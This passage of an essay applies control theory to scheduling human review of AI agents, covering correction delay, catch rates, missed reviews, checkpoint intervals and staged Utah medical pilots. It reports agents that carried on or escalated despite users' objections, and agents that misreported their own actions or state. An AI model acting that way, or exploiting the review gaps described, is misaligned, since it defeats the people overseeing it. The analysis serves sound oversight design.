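longest T = −ln(1 − p × e^(−gL)) / g

For errors that double every 10 minutes, this gives:

| Catch rate | No delay | 2 min delay | 6 min delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | any interval | 29 min | 16 min |
| 80% | 23 min | 17 min | 11 min |
| 60% | 13 min | 11 min | 7 min |
| 36% | 6 min | 5 min | none |

In the column for no delay, L is zero and m becomes (1 − p) × e^(gT), so a reviewer who removes half the damage can let it double at most once between reviews. A perfect reviewer with no delay removes all the damage at every review, however long the interval, but m doesn't measure how much harm the errors do before then.

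The bottom row is for the reviewer in the earlier example, who looks at only half the changes. With a 6-minute delay, this reviewer cannot contain the error on any schedule possible in the model. The fastest schedule starts each review as soon as the previous correction takes effect, which gives m = e^(gL) − p. With a 6-minute delay, m is below 1 only if the catch rate exceeds 52 percent.

Even a perfect reviewer can contain errors only if the delay L is shorter than one doubling time, here 10 minutes. If the log waits 20 minutes in an inbox, L is 26 minutes, and with half-hourly reviews the damage grows by a factor m of 6.7 between reviews, compared with 8 if nobody reviewed the agent. The review removes little because most of the damage present when the correction arrives is too new to have been in the log.

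If errors don't grow (g = 0), m is 1 − p, and neither the interval nor the delay can push it above 1. Both still affect the amount of damage. A database agent that gets 1 percent of its changes wrong adds 1.8 bad records per half-hour interval, and with a catch rate of 36 percent, the number in each snapshot levels off at 5. Doubling the interval doubles that to 10. Choosing an interval is therefore a tradeoff, with no threshold between safe and unsafe ones.

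The growth rate is therefore the most important factor in the model, and nobody has measured it well for deployed agents. If the agent undid 5 percent of its own bad merges each minute, as in the earlier example of self-repair, m would fall from 2.7 to about 0.2 with reviews every half hour.

### Limits on delay

Control theorists have proved similar limits for systems simpler than an agent. In one such system, a quantity grows at a steady rate g while a controller continuously pushes it back in proportion to its size some time L earlier. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) includes a proof that no such correction works, however strong or weak, unless g × L is below 1. For errors that double every 10 minutes, L must be under 14.4 minutes.

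This is looser than the 10 minutes in the containment model, mainly because the controller acts continuously, while a reviewer acts once per interval. The exact number also depends on the kind of controller. Those that use the error's history and rate of change as well as its size can handle delays up to about twice as long. In every version, whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the error grows, so six minutes is short for an error that doubles in an hour but far too long for one that doubles every minute.

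Correcting more strongly doesn't help, because the same proof shows that the stronger a correction is, the less it can be delayed. If errors double every 10 minutes, a correction 10 percent stronger than the growth can be delayed by at most 13.5 minutes. The limit falls to 8.7 minutes for a correction twice as strong as the growth, and to 4 minutes for one five times as strong. With a longer delay, the system swings back and forth more and more widely, like the temperature of a shower when someone keeps turning the tap before the water has had time to respond.

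When review lags behind an agent's work, the reviewer can overcorrect the agent's settings. Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer records, and a reviewer who sees too many wrong merges tells it to require closer matches. The next log still consists mostly of merges made under the old rule, so the reviewer tightens the rule again. An hour later the agent is missing real duplicates, and the reviewer loosens the rule, again based on old results. Corrections to individual records can go wrong in a similar way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewing an agent's work while it runs creates races, in which the outcome depends on which change lands first. For example, if a customer moves house at 10:03 and the reviewer then restores the address from 10:00, the record will be wrong.

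There is some evidence that interventions can harm agents' performance for reasons other than lateness. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a language-model critic interrupted agents when it predicted failure. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 kept going back and starting again until it ran out of steps. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share it left unanswered rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent, and its success rate fell by 26 percentage points. An agent built on GLM-4.7 lost at most 3.7 points. The containment model leaves out this harm because it assumes that corrections only remove damage.

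### Prediction

A controller with a model of how the system behaves can calculate a quantity's current value and correct that, which can work better than reacting to old measurements. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) shows how to do this for a heat-like process with a delayed control. The controller combines the last measurement with the corrections already sent but not yet in effect, and the resulting system behaves mathematically as if it had no delay.

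A reviewer could do something similar by undoing the bad merges in the snapshot and every later merge the agent based on them. If the reviewer traces all of these, the 6 minutes drop out of the formula and m becomes (1 − p) × e^(gT).

The prediction has to be accurate, though. Suppose the reviewer can't trace the later merges individually and assumes that errors double every 10 minutes, when they actually double every 8. The reviewer then undoes 1.52 merges for each one in the snapshot, when the correct number is 1.68. This leaves about 10 percent of the damage, which grows for another 24 minutes, and with half-hourly reviews m is 1.3. A two-minute mistake in the doubling time is therefore enough to make a review fail when it would otherwise have removed all the errors. Using a log that shows which merges led to which others is much safer than estimating how fast they spread.

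### Missed reviews

Reviewers also skip reviews, because they are ill, busy or asleep. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied the equivalent problem for wireless sensors whose readings sometimes fail to arrive. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and assumed that each reading arrives with the same probability, independently of the others. They found a critical arrival rate. Above it, the average squared error of the estimate stays within bounds, and below it the average grows without limit. For a single quantity that multiplies by a factor a between readings,

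critical rate = 1 − 1/a²

In the example, a has an absolute value of 1.25 and the critical rate is 36 percent. Simulations tested the same system with 30 and 40 percent of the readings arriving. At 30 percent, the estimate's error grew dramatically.

Longer runs of missed reviews are less likely, but they give the error more time to grow. If the error doubles between reviews and reviewers miss a quarter of them, each further miss in a run is a quarter as likely but makes the squared error four times as large, so the two effects cancel exactly. To contain an error that doubles every 10 minutes, reviewers must therefore complete more than 75 percent of reviews on a 10-minute schedule and more than 98 percent on a 30-minute one.

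*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical rate also depends on which measure of error must stay bounded. The rate drops from 75 percent to 50 if the goal is to bound the average error instead of the average squared error, which gives more weight to rare, large errors.

An organisation that skips too many reviews could go months without such a disaster and conclude that its schedule works. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that as long as some readings arrive, the uncertainty of the estimate settles into a stable pattern, even well below the critical rate. Below that rate, the average uncertainty is infinite because very long runs of missed readings, though rare, increase it so much.

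This analysis covers only the first half of review, which is knowing the state of a system. It also assumes that missed reviews are independent, but a reviewer on a two-week holiday misses every review in that period. The rates are not directly comparable with the share of agent activity that people review at AI companies, because people there look mainly at cases that automated monitors have already flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts that share at about 0.0001 percent or less, based on Anthropic's reports.

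### How much information a review must carry

A third family of results concerns how much information reaches the controller. Under the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise a growing system only if it receives information faster than the system creates uncertainty. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to the control theorists Tatikonda and Mitter, and a version for noisy systems to Nair and Evans. When a quantity doubles, so does the uncertainty about it, and one well-chosen yes-or-no answer, or one bit, halves that uncertainty. The controller therefore needs at least one bit every 10 minutes, or 3 bits per half hour, for each error that doubles every 10 minutes.

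This minimum is tiny compared with what a person takes in from a single page of a log, so the theorem will seldom limit a careful reviewer. It matters more when the reviewer only approves or rejects actions. A yes or no carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If a reviewer says yes 99 percent of the time, the average answer carries about 0.08 bits, and one such answer every 10 minutes is far below the minimum. However, the theorem applies to a quantity that is always uncertain, and an agent that seldom makes mistakes needs less correction. The minimum also adds up across errors that grow independently, so correcting 50 separate problems takes 50 times as much information as correcting one.

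*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies related ideas to people by treating human feedback as a channel of limited capacity. It covers feedback used to train models, where corrections don't have to arrive by a deadline.

### Move and wait

People who control machines remotely often respond to delayed feedback by stopping after each move to check the result. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long people took to do a simple task with a remote-controlled mechanical hand when its response was delayed. Under some conditions, the researchers could predict this time from the same people's performance without delay. In later experiments, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted a strategy he called "move-and-wait" without being told to. They made a move, waited until they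 could see the result, and then made the next one. The total time depended on how far operators could get before they had to stop and look, and each stop added the same delay. Later work at MIT found that delay slows the parts of a task that need the most precision.

Waiting for a current picture before each action is slower than steering continuously but more stable, because an operator who steers on old pictures risks overshooting. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to remote driving by adding an "act-and-wait" scheme to the distant driver's commands.

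For an AI agent, the equivalent is an approval gate after each batch of work. Suppose the database agent prepares changes for 10 minutes, then stops for 6 while someone reviews them and undoes 80 percent of the bad merges. The errors double once while the agent works and don't grow while it waits, so m is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. If the agent kept working through the same reviews, one every 16 minutes, m would be 1.4 and the errors would keep growing despite the reviews. The waiting agent works at 63 percent of its full speed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast its errors grow. If they only add up instead of multiplying, the agent would lose over a third of its speed to solve a much smaller problem.

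Operators of mechanical hands could see after a short wait whether a move had worked, but reviewers of agents often can't. A bad merge that looks fine after 6 minutes may still look fine after 6 days. Waiting removes the harm done by delay, but it doesn't help reviewers catch errors they can't recognise.

### Control theory in recent work on agents

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply control theory to AI agents, but none of them gives a review interval. The most mathematical is by Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, who study AI agents that help to control physical machinery. Their agents can adjust a controller's settings, switch between controllers, rearrange the control system or change its goal. Each controller is stable if left alone. Switching can still upset the system, so the agent has to wait long enough between switches:

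shortest time between switches = ln(ν) / (γ − β × delay)

Here γ is the rate at which the system recovers from a disturbance, β is the recovery lost per unit of delay, and ν is how much worse a single switch can make things. As the delay grows, the agent must switch less often, and once the delay reaches γ/β, no rate of switching satisfies the formula. Eslami and Yu call the recovery rate a "stability budget" that delay, adaptation and switching all use up. With no delay or adaptation, their formula requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches in a small simulated system, which became unstable below about 1.2 seconds.

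The budget is a helpful way to think about oversight. An organisation that lets an agent change its plans more often should expect to tolerate less delay elsewhere. But Eslami and Yu treat what people tell the agent as an outside signal, with no reviewer inside the loop, and they set the ambiguity of human language to zero. Their condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and they say that checking its assumptions may be difficult for agents based on language models. It also assumes a system that recovers by itself, whereas the damage from bad merges does not repair itself.

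*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a proportion between 0 and 1 that drifts downwards and that human verification pushes back up. With constant verification effort v and drift d, alignment settles at v/(v + d), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. Without verification, it decays exponentially towards zero. Any amount of verification helps in this model, with no threshold to reach, because verification works continuously and without delay and errors don't cause new ones. The model therefore suits a slow decline in quality better than an error that spreads between reviews.

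Other papers use concepts without the calculations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a feedback loop. *The CASE Framework* (2026) relies on the cyberneticist Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator can keep a quantity within bounds only if it has as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. A reviewer who can only approve or stop an agent has two responses to many possible errors. Frequent reviews don't fix this weakness, because the law concerns the range of responses, not their timing.

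### Where the analogy breaks down

Control theory usually deals with quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature or position, but an agent's errors come in whole numbers, and often there is only one. If the catch rate is 60 percent, a single bad merge has a 60 percent chance of being removed and a 40 percent chance of remaining in full. The factor m is therefore an average over many such cases. An error can die out by chance even when m is above 1, especially early on, when there are few copies. If m is below 1, the error can still spread for several intervals before it disappears.

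A more serious problem is that an agent's errors can't be measured on a single scale, as temperature can by a thermostat. Wang and colleagues distinguish seven ways that problems develop in long runs, each with its own measure. For example, they would measure drift by how far the agent has departed from its goal or plan, and external impact by the effects that restoring the agent's state doesn't undo. Another is a lack of the records needed to work out what went wrong, which makes all the others harder to measure. An agent can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

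When people can't measure an AI agent's errors directly, they can partly make up for it by checking samples of its work. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent flags chat messages about bomb plots. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's results with information from other sources. Sampling only the flagged messages would reveal false alarms but not the plots the agent missed.

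Exponential growth is an assumption. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts how many rounds of work a false statement contaminates in a team of AI agents before someone intervenes. The average was 1.0 rounds for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Later intervention leaves more to clean up, but the count rises roughly linearly, and it can't grow faster than the number of rounds. Measuring g would therefore require counting the separate wrong facts or actions in each round.

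The model applies only trivially to irreversible errors. If nobody can undo the damage, p is zero, m cannot be below 1, and the review interval makes no difference to the damage already done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for approval after an irreversible act "notification rather than control".

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures in interactions between people and agents. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but there was no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or escalated despite the user's objection. The objection reached the agent but didn't stop it, so the correction delay in those cases had no upper limit. A model with a fixed L of 6 minutes doesn't account for them because it assumes that the stop button works.

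These objections rule out using the tables above to set a review schedule. The factor of two in the sampling theorem, the critical rates and the bits per minute all depend on assumptions that agents don't meet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls one comparison between overseeing software agents and running an industrial plant "analogical rather than measured", and the same is true of the 16 minutes allowed here for a perfect reviewer.

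The relation between delay and growth is much more general, because it requires only that errors produce more errors before a correction arrives, not that quantities be smooth or follow a particular formula. If each error produces more than one new error on average in that time, correcting only the errors in the logs under review can't keep up, and neither can reviewing equally old logs more often. The reviewer has to shorten the delay, halt the agent or trace the newer errors too. When errors grow, reviewers must also catch a larger share of them if the interval between reviews is longer, and a late review can't contain an action that is already final.

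An organisation can check whether its reviews are keeping up with errors without knowing g, p or L. It can count the errors of the same family that a reviewer finds in successive reviews and divide each count by the previous one. If the catch rate stays about the same, it cancels out and the ratio estimates m. For example, if a reviewer finds four bad merges at 10:00 and 11 at 10:30, all descended from the same mistake, the estimate of m is about 2.7, even if the reviewer finds only half of the bad merges each time. Small counts make the estimate rough, and unrelated new errors would inflate it, so the organisation has to log which merges came from which.

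## How often should a person check?

An organisation whose reviews keep errors from multiplying still has to choose how often to review. More frequent reviews take more of people's time, but longer gaps let an unnoticed error do more damage. Computer engineers worked out a similar tradeoff in the 1970s for programs that crash.

### The square-root rule

A crash can wipe out days of a program's work, so operators save the program's state at intervals and restart from the latest saved copy, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on copying, while saving too rarely forces the program to repeat a lot of work after each crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the interval that loses the least time. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) has a simpler derivation, which also applies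 to reviews of AI agents.

Suppose a review takes C minutes, errors occur every M minutes on average, and a review starts every T minutes. Reviewing then costs C/T minutes per minute of work. An error occurs on average halfway between two reviews, so it spoils about T/2 minutes of work before a review finds it. Errors therefore cost T/(2M) per minute:

cost per minute = C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

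cheapest T = √(2CM)

Suppose the database agent gets one change in 1,500 wrong. At 6 changes a minute, it makes an error every 250 minutes on average. If a review takes 5 minutes, the interval that minimizes the total time lost to reviews and spoiled work is √(2 × 5 × 250), or 50 minutes. Each then takes up 10 percent of the working time.

Young applied the rule to an IBM 360/50 computer that needed 15 seconds to save its state and ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures. The rule gave an interval of 21 minutes between saves. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

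The formula is popular partly because bad estimates do little harm. Reviewing the database agent every 25 minutes or every 100 raises the total overhead only from 20 to 25 percent. Since the interval depends on the square root of M, an organisation would have to misjudge M by a factor of four to make a mistake that large. The square root also means that an agent that makes a tenth as many errors should work only about three times as long between reviews.

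The rule becomes less accurate when reviews take almost as long as the time between errors. An agent that gets 99 percent of its changes right makes an error about every 17 minutes. For this agent, the simple rule gives an interval of 13 minutes, while Daly's more exact formula gives 10 minutes of work followed by a 5-minute review. If the agent stops work during reviews, it would be idle a third of the time. For the agent that makes an error every 250 minutes, Daly's formula gives 52 minutes from the start of one review to the start of the next, which is close enough to the simple rule's 50.

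### Why containment requires shorter intervals

If an error doubles every 10 minutes, a perfect reviewer with a 6-minute delay needs to check at least every 16 minutes to contain it. If the reviewer checked every 50 minutes, about three times that interval, the damage would grow about elevenfold from one review to the next.

The two answers differ because the square-root rule depends only on the time between new errors, while the containment limit depends only on how fast an error grows. For an agent that makes one bad merge a year, the square-root rule would give a very long interval between checks, but that merge could still spread through the database in an afternoon.

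Young could leave growth out because he assumed that operators notice a crash as soon as it happens and that restarting from a checkpoint undoes it completely. In the containment model, this corresponds to a catch rate of 100 percent and no delay, and any interval can then contain an error. An agent's errors are usually silent, so a review has to find them as well as repair them. Changing Young's assumptions shortens the interval considerably:

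| Assumption | Interval for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Square-root rule as it stands | 50 min |
| The reviewer has to discard all work since the last review | 35 min |
| Each review has a 36 percent chance of finding a given error | 23 min |
| Damage doubles every 10 minutes, and each review removes all of it at once | 26 min |
| Damage doubles every 10 minutes, and corrections take 6 minutes | 16 min at most |

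The first four rows give the most efficient intervals, and the last gives the containment limit. In the second row, an error wastes the work from the whole interval instead of half of it, because the reviewer can't separate good changes from bad ones. The third row implies that worse reviewers should check more often, since errors survive several of their reviews. More frequent checks only help if the reviewers stay as attentive.

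In the fourth row, the harm from an error grows over time, so an error that has lasted t minutes loses (e^(gt) − 1)/g minutes of work instead of t. This nearly halves the interval between reviews, even with perfect, instant reviews. The rest of the difference comes from the correction delay, which leaves new errors behind after each review.

The rule also assumes that a minute of spoiled work costs as much as a minute of review. If it costs the company four times as much, the cheapest interval falls from 50 minutes to 25. An organisation can calculate both the cheapest interval and the containment limit, and stay below the shorter one. Swapped dates of birth don't multiply, so only the cheapest interval matters for them. Neither calculation helps with a deleted account that has no backup.

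### Checking between steps

Some agents carry out tasks such as booking a trip in a planned sequence of steps, and can stop for a check after any step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated which steps to stop after, based on how people actually deal with an agent's mistakes.

In an initial study, eight people supervised three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of one task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant would rather have done the work themselves than check every step.

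The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action itself. In one case, the agent's activity list gave July 4 as the chosen start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. A reviewer who read only the list would have approved the booking.

People handled errors in a regular pattern, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. A person compares the result with what they wanted. If it looks wrong, they go through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first bad one, then tell the agent how to fix it. The agent repeats the work from that step onward. Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33.

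In five trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error. The other three were games of Overcooked in which the participant noticed an unexpected result but couldn't find its source, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

### The expected-time calculation

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. If E(i) is the expected time still needed from step i, then

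E(i) = the smallest value, over all choices of j, of
c + P(no error) × E(j) + the sum over m of P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + E(m − 1)]

Here m runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. If all of them are correct, the agent continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects the steps up to m, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and only the steps before m count as verified. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, because the person has to explain it under any schedule. It also leaves out the agent's first run through the steps. A computer solves the formula backwards from the last step, after which no work remains.

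The published example has five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. That takes one unit, with a 15 percent chance of needing two more units and starting again from step 4, so the average is 1.53 units. From step 3, stopping to check after step 4 takes an average of 3.06 units in total, while going straight to step 5 takes 2.39, so the agent should skip the check after step 4.

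In the published solution, an agent starting from step 2 should stop for a check after step 3. Solving the formula by hand with the same numbers gives step 5 instead, at an average cost of 3.2 units rather than 3.7. The full schedule with the lowest cost then has checks after steps 2 and 5.

| Schedule | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| Check after every step | 9.0 units |
| Check only at the end | 9.7 units |
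| Check after steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |

Either way, the checks belong near the unreliable early steps. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule placed more checks where the agent's success rate fell to 75 percent.

If all steps are alike and errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(2c / (q × (d + r))), where q is the chance of an error at each step. Zhou and colleagues' settings for image editing are 10 seconds to confirm (c), 3 to inspect (d), 10 to redo (r) and a 9 percent chance of error, which gives about four steps.

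### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule against checking only at the end, which they found was the usual practice among existing agents. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised an agent on shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks of 8 to 16 steps, using both methods for each kind of task. With their schedule, the average time per task fell 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for Overcooked and 7 percent for image editing.

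With intermediate checks, participants spent more total time confirming results, although each confirmation was 38 percent shorter because it covered fewer steps. They made up for this by spending 17 percent less time on diagnosis and 22 percent less on redoing work. Thirty-nine participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end.

The saving depended heavily on where the error was:

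| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

Catching an early error quickly saves a lot of work, because the error can spoil many later steps. If the error comes late, a single check at the end catches it almost as soon as frequent checks would, and the earlier checks are wasted.

The experiment used simulated agents with fixed speeds and prepared mistakes, which made the comparison fair. But all six trials that Zhou and colleagues compared for each person contained an error. At the success rates they assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. The 13.54 percent saving therefore applies to runs with an error, and the average saving over all runs could be smaller.

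The assumed success rates, between 87.5 and 93 percent per step, are also low for today's agents. Zhou and colleagues derived them from their earlier runs of agents, and noted that the rates were consistent with overall success of about 30 percent on multi-step benchmarks. In their simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when the per-step success rate is 70 percent or less, but only one check, at the end, when it is 99 percent. Under the model, then, the best schedule for a reliable agent on a short task is the single final check that most participants disliked.

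The experiment also had no group that checked at evenly spaced or randomly chosen steps, so it shows that people benefit from intermediate checks but not that they need this formula to decide when to check. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with random ones only in simulations.

The model assumes that once one step is wrong, every later state is wrong until a person steps in. Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes, and the model would then schedule too many checks. The model also assumes that a person who confirms a result always notices an error, which would lead it to schedule too few checks, because the eight people in the first study did not always notice errors.

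The model also counts only time, and it treats every error as fixable by redoing the step. This holds for a shopping cart before payment, but not for an email the agent has already sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. In the model, the agent also waits at each check, so the results don't cover reviews done while the agent keeps working.

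### When errors come in clusters

The square-root rule assumes that errors arrive independently. Young knew that real failures often come in bunches, because people believe they have fixed the cause when they haven't. If an agent's errors cluster too, a reviewer who has just found one should check again sooner than usual.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors cluster in recorded sessions of coding agents on GitHub. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown where the script was. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at code containing that step. Yan and colleagues call the failed read an action error and the false report a state error.

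They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

current error rate = background rate + a contribution from each past error, which fades with time

The model was fitted to some of 163 sessions from five software projects and tested on 78 of the rest, which contained 52 errors. It predicted when those errors occurred better than a model that ignored past errors, by 10 units on a logarithmic scale (90 percent interval 3 to 18). The result was similar for predicting whether a failure would occur at each decision in a second dataset of 950 agent runs.

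This is modest evidence for clustering. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the error labels provisional, and they had tried different versions of the model before the larger test. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard stretch of work could produce several errors in a row.

They then built a simulation in which a supervisor can leave the agent alone or take over, and can choose how carefully to check its work while in charge. Human control carries a larger penalty than leaving the agent in charge, and each handover adds another, but careful checking makes errors less likely to trigger others. A learning program found a policy that takes control more readily after a burst of errors. During quiet periods under human control, it checks less carefully and hands the work back more readily. The policy scored better than leaving either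 the agent or the human in charge throughout.

The share of time under human control varied enormously with the settings. These figures are for simulations that start with the agent in charge:

| Setting | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% |
| Errors trigger others half as strongly | 0.9% |
| Errors trigger others 1.5 times as strongly | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
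| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

The recorded sessions support the idea that errors cluster, but the simulation's costs and its benefit from checking are assumptions, so organisations should not take 46 percent as a target.

The simulated supervisor also sees every error immediately. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection would let errors accumulate before a takeover and could make sustained supervision more valuable. This is a major limitation for agents whose mistakes stay hidden, because a log may show no errors either because nothing has gone wrong or because nobody has noticed. In the second case, a policy that reduces supervision during quiet periods would reduce it while errors are going undetected.

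A reviewer can use the idea without the full model by checking more often after finding an error. If a bad merge suggests that the database agent now makes an error every 25 minutes instead of every 250, the square-root rule cuts the interval between checks from 50 minutes to 16.

### Checking less as evidence builds

A new agent has no record for estimating M, so an organisation can begin by checking everything and check less as the record grows. A pilot in Utah takes this approach. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using an AI system there to prescribe acne treatments applied to the skin. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the system treats mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

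ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages:

- **Up to 100 patients:** two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
- **Up to 500 patients:** the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
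- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human.

Becker's Hospital Review instead described the final sample as weekly. To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

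An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design with larger numbers. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. They then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

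### What a clean sample proves

Suppose physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 acne prescriptions. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97^100, or just under 5 percent. A clean sample of 100 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 percent. In general, the upper limit after n clean cases is about 3/n:

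| Cases without an error | Error rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

A 3 percent error rate would be tolerable for some skin creams but terrible for blood thinners, which the renewal pilot includes. Similarly, even if the pilot meets its target of no serious adverse events in a hundred patients, the true rate could still be almost 3 percent, and some side effects may take longer than four weeks to appear.

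The 95 percent agreement target is less strict than requiring a sample with no disagreements. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system just meets the target, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10 percent. Some disagreement is normal even between physicians. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. The acne pilot can measure both rates in its first stage, because two physicians judge each case independently.

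In the final stage, nine out of ten routine prescriptions go unreviewed. Suppose the system issues 1,000 a month and 10 of them share a mistake. A 10 percent sample has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the 10. If only one prescription is wrong, the chance is 10 percent. Sampling can reveal a repeated mistake, but it does little to protect a patient whose prescription contains an unusual one. Drawing the 10 percent sample weekly instead of monthly would reduce the average wait for a review from about 15 days to 3 or 4, but it wouldn't catch a larger share of errors.

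Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the consumer group sent before the acne pilot began, cites medical scholars' concern that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Review in the final stage is indeed episodic. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error can do and whether the evidence from the early stages still applies. A clean record is weak evidence of how the system will perform with a new version of the model or a different group of patients, so either change is a reason to return to full review.

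The same arithmetic gives the database agent a schedule for relaxing its reviews. After n changes without an error, the error rate is probably below 3/n, which gives a cautious value of M for the square-root rule:

| Changes checked without finding an error | Error rate below | Average time between errors at least | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 17 min | 13 min |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 67 min | 26 min |
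| 4,500 | 0.07% | 250 min | 50 min |

Doubling the interval between checks requires four times as much evidence. At 10 seconds per change, a person would need 12.5 hours to check 4,500 changes. The limits on the error rate hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. If they spot only 80 percent of the errors in the changes they read, each limit rises by a quarter. If errors can double every 10 minutes, the interval should stay below 16 minutes however long the agent goes without a detected error.

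### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, but it sets no general review interval. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A company could therefore justify reviewing one agent every 5 minutes and another every week.

The article does require checks in every case for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This amounts to an approval gate with two reviewers, like the first stage of the acne pilot.

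Utah writes its requirements into individual contracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and relaxes the law for Nolla Health only if the company follows its own proposal and safety protocol. This lets the state set a different review schedule for each product, and it can use the monthly performance data it receives to judge whether the schedule still makes sense.

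## How much do human reviewers catch, and does asking more often help?

People may pay less attention to each check the more often an agent asks for one, so adding checks could reduce the total number of errors removed. The containment model doesn't account for this, because its catch rate, p, is fixed for each reviewer.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. For a coding study, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and answer an agent's permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

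The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

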